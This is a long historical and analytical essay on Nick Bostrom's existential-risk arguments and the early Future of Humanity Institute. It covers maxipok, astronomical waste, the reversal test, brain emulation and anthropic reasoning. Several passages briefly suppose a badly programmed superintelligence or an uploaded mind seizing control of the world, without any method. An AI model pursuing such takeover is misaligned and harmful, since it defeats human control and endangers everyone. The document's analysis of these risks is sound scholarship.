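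Engineered disease was fifth on Bostrom's list, but it had the most concrete evidence of any new technology there. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and had published the work openly.

### A ranking without numbers

Bostrom gave some risks more weight than others. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking. He called asteroids and physics disasters "lesser" risks that people could reduce fairly cheaply, for example by increasing funding for asteroid surveys. He had nothing to add to the vast literature on nuclear war.

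Bostrom's most detailed policy advice was about nanotechnology. If a laboratory built a general-purpose machine for assembling things atom by atom, and no defence was ready, he wanted an international coalition to control its use and monitor everyone who had it. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, the coalition would have to use or threaten force, even if that country had attacked nobody.

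The ranking of bangs is only a partial guide to the danger from AI, because superintelligence also appears among the shrieks. Suppose that deliberate misuse of nanotechnology has a 6% chance of ending civilisation and a nanotechnology accident has a 1% chance, while a badly programmed superintelligence has a 3% chance of causing a bang and a 5% chance of causing a shriek. AI would then be the bigger danger, by 8% to 7%, although nanotechnology heads the list of bangs. These figures fit Bostrom's order, but so would others that make AI a much smaller danger than nanotechnology.

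AI also appears in several other entries. The uploaded mind takes over by improving its own intelligence, just as an AI might. A small group could found the repressive world regime by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper begins with digital minds that copy themselves almost instantly and outcompete anyone who spends time on things like play. He thought a friendly superintelligence was one institution that might prevent this. He therefore already had much of the material to argue that AI affects most other risks, but he presented it under separate headings.

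Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no date and did not divide the figure among the risks, so nobody could use it to decide which risks to spend money on.

### Maxipok and differential technological development

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for setting priorities, which he called *maxipok*: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. The rule favours the action that most reduces the total risk. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and engineered disease a 3% chance. Spending a million dollars on AI safety would cut the risk from AI to 9.9%, while spending it on vaccines would cut the risk from disease to 2.8%. Maxipok favours the vaccines, although AI is the greater danger,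 because they remove twice as much risk. If the money could reduce the risk from AI by more than the risk from disease, the rule would favour AI safety.

Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. The worst case is always extinction, because some cosmic accident could destroy humanity whatever anyone did. He joked that following maximin would therefore mean partying as though there were no tomorrow.

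His other principle was *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial value, and a single breach of the ban might be fatal if the technology was a self-copying weapon. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order.

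Suppose a new weapon arrives in 2030 and the defence against it in 2040, and each year in between carries a 2% risk of extinction. The total risk is about 18%. If researchers bring the defence forward by five years and governments delay the weapon by three, only two dangerous years remain and the risk falls to about 4%. The world gets the same two technologies in both cases. Bostrom applied this idea to biotechnology by proposing to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

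Bostrom (2009) later gave a more general reason to think about the order in which technologies arrive. In *The Future of Humanity*, he conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, they can't avoid the dangerous capabilities forever, but the outcome may still depend on which capabilities come first and what institutions exist by then.

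Both principles apply to asteroids and viruses as well as to AI, so neither singles out a particular danger. But when Bostrom applied differential development, he named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting, for the reason given in the ordering argument. He also recommended surveillance and enhancing human intelligence, though he admitted that dictators could abuse surveillance. Someone who expected the first superintelligence to have bad goals would use the same principle to argue for slowing its development.

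Yudkowsky was already using almost the same rule to defend a single project. On 30 April 2001, twelve days before Bostrom posted his paper to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky borrowed Bostrom's term "existential" and asked on the list whether the paper was out yet. He offered the ordering argument as his answer to how to minimise such risks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore agreed about the goal but differed in how many dangers they thought worth studying to reach it.

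In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise maxipok for ignoring ways of making a surviving civilisation better. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable. If a full future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Maxipok recommends accepting the government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

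They argue that focusing only on existential risk would be justified if nearly all likely futures were either almost worthless or close to the best possible, and they doubt that this is so. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, their forum post about the article, replied that most changes with predictable effects over such long periods would leave the future less than a tenth as good, and so would count as existential catastrophes. The commenter also complained that they had replaced Bostrom's rule with a more precise one. The complaint is fair, since Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb and said there were other moral objectives. But the example still shows that the rule can fail badly when someone accepts a permanent but moderate loss to avoid a small risk of extinction.

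### The price of a second

Bostrom had said that existential disaster would be enormously bad without working out how bad. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, attempted this by estimating how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. Using designs that others had published, he estimated that an advanced civilisation could use the resources around each star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. That gives

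10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each simulated person lives for a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubted that a person could exist in a computer, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming 10 billion biological humans around each star. It is still more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

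This looks like an overwhelming case for faster technology, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can hope to change the date of settlement by a few years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, bringing it forward by one year gains a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of never getting there by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, which is worth as much as

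0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

Bostrom therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard utilitarian, someone who wants as much total well-being as possible. By this reasoning, the only strong reason to speed up a technology is that having it sooner would make humanity safer.

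The conclusion depends on several moral premises. Future lives must be worth living, and a person's welfare must not count for less because many other happy people exist, or for much less because it comes later. Bostrom allowed for some discounting of the future, but an ordinary annual rate overturns the conclusion. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, an endless future is worth only about 100 present years, and a delay of one year loses 1% of its value. A percentage point of risk is then worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million.

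Bostrom's calculation gives much the same result whether someone values only pleasure or also values friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they think more of what they value is better.

### People who may never exist

The most disputed premise is that failing to create a happy person is a loss. Nearly all of the 10²⁹ lives belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and many readers think that nobody can be harmed by not being born. These readers may well agree that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but they can leave the possible people out of the calculation, and then the numbers are no longer astronomical.

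Bostrom replied to readers who care only about people who exist or will exist. He first assumed that nobody alive today will survive to enjoy the settled universe. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. Bostrom considered this roughly comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so for these readers existential risk is very important but doesn't outweigh everything else. Their priorities should depend on where they can do the most good.

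He then argued that they should assign at least a 1% chance to some people now alive surviving that long, since researchers might find a way to stop ageing. If those people could live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, even a 1% chance of doing so would be worth an astronomical amount to them, and extinction would eliminate that chance.

This reply works only if extra resources keep making a person's life better. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but he thought extra years and greater mental powers might not lose their value in the same way. Even if he was right, the reply does not support all of his original conclusion. People die while they wait for the new medicine, so anyone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed.

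How far this can shift the balance became clear when Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the case for existing people in detail. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, as long as

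(1 − risk of annihilation) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. When he allowed safety to improve with time, some delay was often best, but usually less than ten years. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that he had left out the impersonal view, which includes possible future people, and other factors that matter to an overall judgement. In 2003 he had argued that even millions of years could be a fair price for a little more safety. Both results follow from his arithmetic, and the main difference is whose lives he counted.

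### One danger or many

The 2003 argument implies that people who accept its premises should reduce existential risk, but not which risk they should work on. Anyone sure that AI is the danger they can do most about should work only on AI, because an hour spent on asteroids would reduce risk less. People who are unsure have a reason to study several dangers before committing to one.

In *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a LessWrong contributor criticized the Singularity Institute's case for putting AI first. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence within one to ten decades, probably towards the early end of that range, and the contributor agreed that AI should come first if he was right. But the institute had published no detailed case for that forecast and no numerical comparison with other risks, so the contributor preferred to gather more information about all of them. A note added in 2014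 says these criticisms no longer applied to the institute, by then called MIRI.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a broad programme. Suppose an institute can pay one researcher for ten years. Each year spent on disease cuts the total risk by 0.04 percentage points. Each year spent on AI cuts it by 0.10 points if the worry about AI is sound and by nothing if it isn't, and the institute thinks the chances are even. Ten years on AI would cut the risk by 0.50 points on average and ten years on disease by 0.40, so AI is the better bet even though the institute has no idea whether the worry is sound.

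It can do better still by spending the first year studying the question. The other nine years then go to AI if the answer is yes, which cuts the risk by 0.90 points, or to disease if it is no, which cuts it by 0.36. The average is 0.63. But an institute that is already 95% sure about AI expects 0.95 points from starting at once and only about 0.87 from studying the question first. In this example, it should skip the study once it is more than about 78% sure. It should also skip it if a year of study would leave it as uncertain as before, which is a real possibility with technologies that don't exist yet.

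## 2005 to 2008: what the Future of Humanity Institute was founded to study and what it worked on

In 2005 the new Future of Humanity Institute gave Bostrom the chance to build a research programme almost as broad as his list of risks. The institute did not yet have its own website, so it announced itself on one of his web pages. It aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". Its "initial research portfolio" had four programmes and mentioned AI once, as an example.

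One programme covered global catastrophic risks, without naming a particular danger. FHI would ask what most threatens human survival, how probable the various disasters are, how to study them, and whether anyone can reduce the risks cheaply. Two programmes concerned human enhancement. One was about using science and medicine to improve thinking, mood, healthy lifespan and reproductive choices, and the other was about how people judge such changes and whether their judgments are justified. The last programme covered future technologies, including how "radical technologies such as molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence" would influence the human future. It also included some puzzles from anthropics, such as the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity has left from a person's place in the order of all human births.

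FHI listed AI as something that might transform human life for better or worse, not specifically as a threat to survival. Half of the programmes were about enhancement, and FHI said its work would provide background missing from bioethics debates. A reader who did not know Bostrom's earlier papers could have mistaken the institute for an adventurous medical ethics centre.

According to Timelines, Bostrom described three streams of work at the welcome event: enhancement, catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying very large questions. In October 2007, the Lifeboat Foundation (2007), an American non-profit concerned with existential risks, gave James Martin an award for founding FHI. By then, FHI had merged its two enhancement programmes and given "methodology and rationality" its own programme, but it still had no separate programme for AI.

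### What James Martin paid for

Martin believed that the 21st century would make or break humanity. When his school at Oxford opened, he said that leading thinkers should work on problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself". *Visit to the James Martin Institute*, a blog post from the American forecasting organisation IFTF, quotes a report on the launch that gives the endowment as £3 million a year. The school funded most of its institutes for three years, based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives. The first group also included institutes for ageing, environmental change and the future of the mind.

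Those institutes had fairly specific subjects. Sandberg recalls that the school wanted FHI to look for long-term issues that cut across them. The school's director, Ian Goldin, also expected researchers to answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change anything. In *Ideas into Action*, a review of its first ten years, the school said that to get its support, research had to be of the highest academic quality, address global problems, depend on the school's help to happen at all, and have an effect outside universities.

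This brief encouraged breadth, since a donor who pays for a survey of many possible developments may not be happy with a report on only one. But it left FHI free to study AI, and it didn't specifically call for work on enhancement.

FHI's budget was £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the next. It had a director and three researchers, so the budget came to about £51,000 and then £66,000 per person, including salaries and all other expenses. FHI later estimated that a postdoctoral researcher cost about $200,000 for two years, including travel and overheads. At that rate, one AI specialist would have taken roughly a quarter of the early budget.

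The people FHI did hire worked on other subjects. Timelines has Sandberg arriving in January 2006 and Rebecca Roache later that year, to study the ethics of enhancement and new technology. Rafaela Hillerbrand, who was to work on decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel, whose field was theoretical ethics, joined in December. That makes four researchers, one more than Sandberg counts. FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford centre two years older, and Sandberg describes FHI as growing up inside and alongside it.

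### The work of the first three years

FHI's first large project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with money from the European Union. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists four areas: cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and life extension. The University of Bristol coordinated the project, and FHI and the Uehiro Centre took on cognition. The researchers had to document scientific advances, assess their ethics, help policymakers and inform the public.

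In its 2004 work programme, before FHI existed, the EU had asked for research on enhancing "human mental and physical capacities". A group that wanted this money could decide how to write about enhancement, but it could not propose to write about the control of superintelligent machines instead. Sandberg says FHI tried to deliver what the grant required while creating "a protected space" for the questions its members really cared about.

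The events that Timelines and Sandberg record from these years give some idea of the mixture. The table's last column gives the programme each event fits best.

| Date | Event | Closest programme |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | International Methodology Workshop | Methodology |
| May 2006 | ENHANCE workshop on cognition | Enhancement |
| March 2007 | ENHANCE workshop on cognition | Enhancement |
| May 2007 | Whole Brain Emulation Workshop | Future technologies |
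| June 2007 | Conference on how rational people with different views can reach agreement | Methodology |
| Around autumn 2007 | Existential Risk Workshop | Catastrophic risks |
| July 2008 | Global Catastrophic Risks Conference | Catastrophic risks |

None of these was specifically about AI, though AI was one of the subjects at the 2008 conference.

By its own count, FHI published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations between November 2005 and July 2007, and had 32 more papers in preparation. That is almost four papers, articles and chapters a month. Such a small staff is unlikely to have started and finished all of them in 21 months, so the count probably includes work by associates and pieces that people had begun before they arrived.

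Sandberg concedes that FHI may have done a fair amount of this research to satisfy grants, and that some people worried about its lack of focus. Some publications were unrelated to any of the four programmes. In August 2007, for example, Guy Kahane of FHI published a volume of essays on Wittgenstein and his interpreters that he had edited with two colleagues.

### The reversal test

The enhancement work was serious philosophy, and one paper became a standard reference. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagined a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent and asked whether the long-term results would be good overall. (Ord, a philosopher, later became one of FHI's best-known researchers.) Nobody can calculate the answer, so people have to rely partly on intuition, which Bostrom and Ord suspected is biased towards whatever already exists.

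They had evidence that people are biased in this way about other things. In one study, researchers offered electricity customers in California six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had much more reliable service than the rest. Of these, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable service, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. The merits of the two services can't easily explain both results.

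The reversal test checks for this bias by asking about a change in the opposite direction. Someone might think that a safe pill to improve everyone's memory by a tenth would do more harm than good, because people would hold grudges for longer. The test then asks about a pill that makes everyone's memory a tenth worse. Grudges would fade sooner, but hardly anyone would want that pill. A person who rejects both pills must think that human memory is already at about the best level, since a small change either way would make things worse.

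That would be quite a coincidence. An arbitrary level of memory is very unlikely to be the best one, and from almost any other level, a change in one direction would be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord argue that anyone who rejects both changes should give a reason for thinking that our present level is the best, and that we should suspect bias if they give none. They don't claim this proves that a better memory would be good.

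They considered four possible reasons, taking intelligence as their example:

- **Evolution may have found the best level already.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But a larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, and both costs mattered far more to early humans than they do in a country with plenty of food and caesarean sections. Evolution also favours traits that spread genes, which are not always traits that make people's lives go well.
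- **The change itself may cost too much.** The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Smarter children might need new school curricula, but society would pay that cost once and keep the benefits.
- **The change may be too risky.** Bostrom and Ord replied that unexpected benefits are possible as well as unexpected harms. If our apelike ancestors had debated whether to become as intelligent as we are, they could not have foreseen music or literature.
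- **There may be no moral duty to create people with better lives.** Even someone who believes this would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint, and so has to explain why raising it would not be good.

Bostrom and Ord then combined these considerations in a second test. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and nearly everyone would agree to use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. If they would not put poison back in the water to prevent this, they seem to accept that a more intelligent population would be better, and then it is hard to see why they should refuse the therapy when there has been no accident.

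The story is persuasive, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Poisoning people is wrong whatever it does to average intelligence, and a reader's horror may have little to do with how good the results would be. Bostrom and Ord said they were comparing only consequences, but it is hard to judge the consequences without also reacting to the poisoning.

Bostrom and Ord also accepted that some preferences for the present state pass the test. If everyone became four inches taller, society would have to adapt its clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious gain. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children. He seems to think that parents already have too much, so his objection also passes. Clarke (2016) later argued that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they had missed one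 way of answering it.

The reply about risk is the part most relevant to FHI's priorities. Bostrom and Ord argued that more intelligent people might be better at stopping pandemics and at noticing threats that nobody has yet understood, and that this could be a strong reason to develop enhancement as soon as possible. On this view, research on enhancement also serves maxipok. But more intelligent people might also invent dangerous weapons sooner, so the argument depends on which effect is larger. Yudkowsky had also objected in 1999 that enhancement would take too long to help. Bostrom and Ord gave the point only one paragraph of a 24-page paper, and the rest would interest a philosopher who had never thought about human extinction.

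### Copying a brain

On 26 and 27 May 2007, FHI brought together experts on neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss *whole brain emulation*, the technical name for uploading. The idea is to scan a particular brain in such detail that a computer model of it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The participants concentrated on what engineers would have to do and avoided questions about ethics and personal identity.

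In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a technical roadmap. They assumed that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, much as a person can copy out a page in a language they can't read. The engineers would need a record of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next.

The difficulty depends greatly on how much detail matters. A model of the electrical activity inside neurons might divide the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments, with 1,000 operations for each compartment at each of 10,000 steps a second. It would need

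10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations a second.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level of detail. They used separate trends for supercomputers and ordinary machines because supercomputers were improving faster.

| What the model has to include | Operations a second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
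| Neurons that send signals to one another | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical substances inside each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

They concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if a model of the brain's electrical activity is detailed enough. The dates in the table cover only computing power. Someone would still have to scan the brain, trace its connections automatically and work out from the images how each connection behaves.

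In their introduction, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that brain emulation had a well-defined goal and that one could list the improvements needed to reach it, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". They also answered the complaint that the study was premature by arguing that when the stakes may be extremely high, people should use the best methods they have, even weak ones. That argument applies equally to AI, but in 2008 they evidently thought that brain emulation gave them more to analyse.

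The two subjects overlap, since a working emulation would be a machine with human intelligence that its owner could copy at will. An uploaded mind that takes over the world was the first of the "shrieks" on Bostrom's 2002 list. But the reasons Sandberg and Bostrom gave for the study in its introduction were mostly hopeful or academic, such as benefits to neuroscience, enormous economic effects, "digital immortality" and a new way to test theories of the mind.

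### Principle or money

The way FHI's members chose topics could explain why they worked on so many at once. In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom described "an opportunistic research agenda" that concentrated on questions people could analyse and where new insights would help humanity most. According to Sandberg, they tried to find important topics that others had overlooked, show that progress was possible, and pass each topic on once it had enough researchers. They would leave even a worthy subject alone if someone else could study it equally well.

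The roadmap fits this principle very well. Few people were studying brain emulation as a whole, the problem broke down into parts that experts could discuss, and a conventional funding panel in philosophy would have been very unlikely to ask for such a report. FHI's staff had some freedom, and they used part of it to work on subjects other than AI.

ENHANCE is much harder to explain as a choice of an important subject that others neglected. Enhancement was already a busy field. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, had produced a long report on it, and the EU was offering grants. Hardly any academics were working on the dangers of superintelligence, so AI would have been the better choice by that standard. FHI's members might still have preferred enhancement because it was easier to make progress on, but the grant is a simpler explanation.

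Bostrom gave this explanation himself in a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, in the comment about chasing academic funding pots that Sandberg quotes. Another participant asked how much of an unrestricted donation would pay for research that someone with the Singularity Institute's view of the future would consider highly relevant. Bostrom replied that a high fraction would, and that his own preferences for using such money probably matched that person's quite well.

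This is strong evidence about 2011 but weaker evidence about 2006, because Bostrom's preferences may have changed. By 2011 he had spent two years on a book that was increasingly about AI. He was also writing for people who might otherwise give to the Singularity Institute, and had a reason to stress what the two institutes had in common. But Sandberg also says that members felt strong pressure in the early years to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. A paper on bias in medical ethics easily met that standard, while one on how to give a superintelligence good goals might not have.

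Money can't be the whole explanation either. Bostrom had published on genetic enhancement in 2003, before he had an institute to fund, and had recommended enhancing human intelligence as a way to reduce existential risk. He also said in 2011 that what FHI could study depended on the abilities and interests of the people it could hire. Few academics already worked on AI risk in 2006, so a larger budget would not have let FHI hire many of them.

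FHI later gave its enhancement work little prominence in accounts of its own history. In a document that Open Philanthropy (2014) published, FHI listed four standout achievements from its earlier years, three on catastrophic risks and one on brain emulation. It mentioned enhancement and AI risk only in a fifth, catch-all item. FHI was describing itself to a possible donor, but the list fits Bostrom's claim that he would not have chosen some of the early work.

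The founding portfolio's single mention of AI is therefore poor evidence of how much the staff worried about it. Sandberg writes that AI was "one of the risks that most concerned us", although it was not yet a core part of their academic research. He wrote this in 2024, long after FHI had become famous for its work on AI, but Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence from 1999 and 2002 support his account.

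## 2005 to 2010: Oxford's methods for judging any rare catastrophe

FHI's research on method was more relevant to extinction than its work on enhancement was. People usually estimate a risk by counting how often the event has happened, as an insurer counts house fires. No one can do this for human extinction because of the selection effects studied in anthropics.

In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg illustrates the problem with a fishing net that lets small fish escape. FHI's researchers tried to work out how much one can still infer from a record without catastrophes.

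Bostrom was interested in the subject before the institute and its grants existed. He had already proposed a mathematical theory of selection effects, partly to deal with a puzzle about how long humanity will last (Bostrom 2000).

### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter discovered this puzzle, called the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. It assumes that people should reason as if they were random samples from all the humans who will ever live.

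*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* uses two possible futures. In one, humanity dies out within a century, after 200 billion people have lived. In the other, it settles the galaxy and the total reaches 200 trillion. About 60 billion people have been born so far. The chance of being any particular one of them, such as number 60 billion, is 1,000 times greater if the total is 200 billion. Suppose that the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives early extinction a 5% chance. Taking birth order into account raises this to

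0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

The main objection to the doomsday argument is that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argued that this makes the long future 1,000 times more probable before anyone considers birth order. This cancels the effect of birth order, and the chance of early extinction returns to 5%.

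Olum compared being born to being picked for an experiment. The experimenter tosses a coin, picks ten people from a large pool if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. Anyone who is picked should strongly suspect tails. If she then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms, she should again consider heads and tails equally likely.

Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, rejected Olum's defence of that assumption but still thought the doomsday argument was inconclusive. The assumption has the strange consequence that anyone who accepts it should be almost sure, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains an enormous number of people.

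Another difficulty is deciding whom to include in the sample, which could be only humans, or also chimpanzees or whatever humans evolve into. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) offers a method whose main conclusions are the same for any large enough group.

If the doomsday argument is right, it raises the probability of early extinction from every cause by the same factor. Asteroids, viruses and AI stay in the same order of likelihood, so the argument can't help anyone choose between them.

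### A limit from the age of the Earth

In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a way to put an upper limit on the probability of one group of catastrophes. Physicists had suggested several ways a planet might suddenly be destroyed. A tiny black hole could swallow it, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of unusual matter, could convert it into more of the same. The worst would be vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light.

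Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years, but Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this does not show that catastrophes such as vacuum decay are rare. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, observers would find a long record of survival, because they would be living in one of the few places it had missed.

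Tegmark and Bostrom could judge the risk from black holes and strangelets by looking elsewhere in space, where the other planets in the solar system and many very old stars have survived. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive as soon as anyone could see it. They therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, it would destroy most regions before late planets could form and produce observers, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early.

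Suppose that half of all habitable planets form 5 billion years after the Big Bang and half form 9 billion years after it. A region with a late planet has to survive an extra 4 billion years before its observers appear. If vacuum decay occurs once per billion years on average, the chance of surviving that long is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, and fewer than 2% of observers live on late planets. If it occurs once per 10 billion years, the chance is 67%, and about 40% of observers live on late planets. People who live on a late planet therefore have good reason to favour the lower rate.

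Tegmark and Bostrom used a realistic estimate of when habitable planets form to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. At 95% confidence, the limit was once per 2.5 billion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent found a gap in the first version of the argument. His *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) pointed out that an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If each planet is in danger only after it forms, and the danger is constant, a late planet is as likely to produce observers as an early one, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the risk. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's age only to set a limit on the risk of vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets.

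Tegmark and Bostrom also applied their limit to particle accelerators, which some people feared might set off one of these disasters. A safety report for the American Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider suggested that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as the collider would. Their limit therefore implied a risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

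Kent disagreed, arguing that the safety report's most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only 10, and that one in a trillion may not be small when all future generations are at stake. Bostrom's figures from *Astronomical Waste* support the second point. If humanity could otherwise have 10³⁸ lives in a single century, a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10²⁶ lives.

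Tegmark and Bostrom's list of outside threats included a hostile race of space-colonising robots. But they said their limit did not generally apply to disasters that people cause with new technology, such as nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology, and concluded that "we still have plenty to worry about". They did not mention human-made AI, but the same exception applies to it.

### The anthropic shadow

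Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the idea to disasters that people might survive, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the chance that one happens in some past period and Q the chance that it kills everyone if it happens. (The paper uses Q for the chance of survival, which gives the same result.)

People can be around afterwards in two ways. There may have been no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or they may have survived one, which has probability P(1 − Q). These add up to 1 − PQ, so the chance that survivors find an eruption in their past is

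P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ).

Dividing the true probability, P, by this gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence factor:

(1 − PQ) ÷ (1 − Q).

If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.9, the factor is

(1 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.55 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5.

If volcanoes erupt on 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets and kill everyone on 450, people remain on 550 planets and find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them. They might put the risk of an eruption at 50 in 550, or about 9%, when it was 50%.

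The factor grows without limit as Q approaches 1. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of disasters that survivors can't find in their past, and thought this shadow could hide the true risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares. They proposed using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that pass near the Earth instead of relying on craters. According to *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, the editors of the journal *Risk Analysis* named the article their best paper of the year.

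The philosopher Teruji Thomas, of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks the correction is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that, for a given true rate, survivors will find too few eruptions. But geologists are trying to infer the rate from the eruptions they have found, and for that purpose the long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low.

Suppose that humanity has lived through 11 periods with one eruption, that each eruption is 90% likely to kill everyone, and that the chance of an eruption per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. In the cases where humanity survives, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2 as if it is 1 in 11. This is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But humanity is about 281 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in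 2. Together, the two facts favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. A simple count of eruptions also gives 1 in 11.

Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill who studies the Earth's history. She would exist whatever happened here, so she can treat our survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, has the same geological records. He could not have found a fatal eruption in them, but Thomas argues that the records support the same conclusion for him.

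Thomas has the better case, at least for simple models like this one. A defender of the shadow could reply that Jack has to take his own existence for granted, so he can't count survival as evidence and only the factor of 4 remains. But then Jack and Jill should disagree about the same volcano even after sharing everything they know about it, which is hard to believe. This is close to the dispute over the doomsday argument, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the underlying principles.

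The same reasoning suggests that Tegmark and Bostrom were too cautious. Thomas calculates that if people can count the survival of their region of space since the Big Bang as evidence, the 95% limit on the rate of vacuum decay falls from once per 2.5 billion years to once per 4.5 billion years.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Selection effects are only one way to get a tiny probability wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered the more ordinary possibility that an expert has made a mistake. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

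P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

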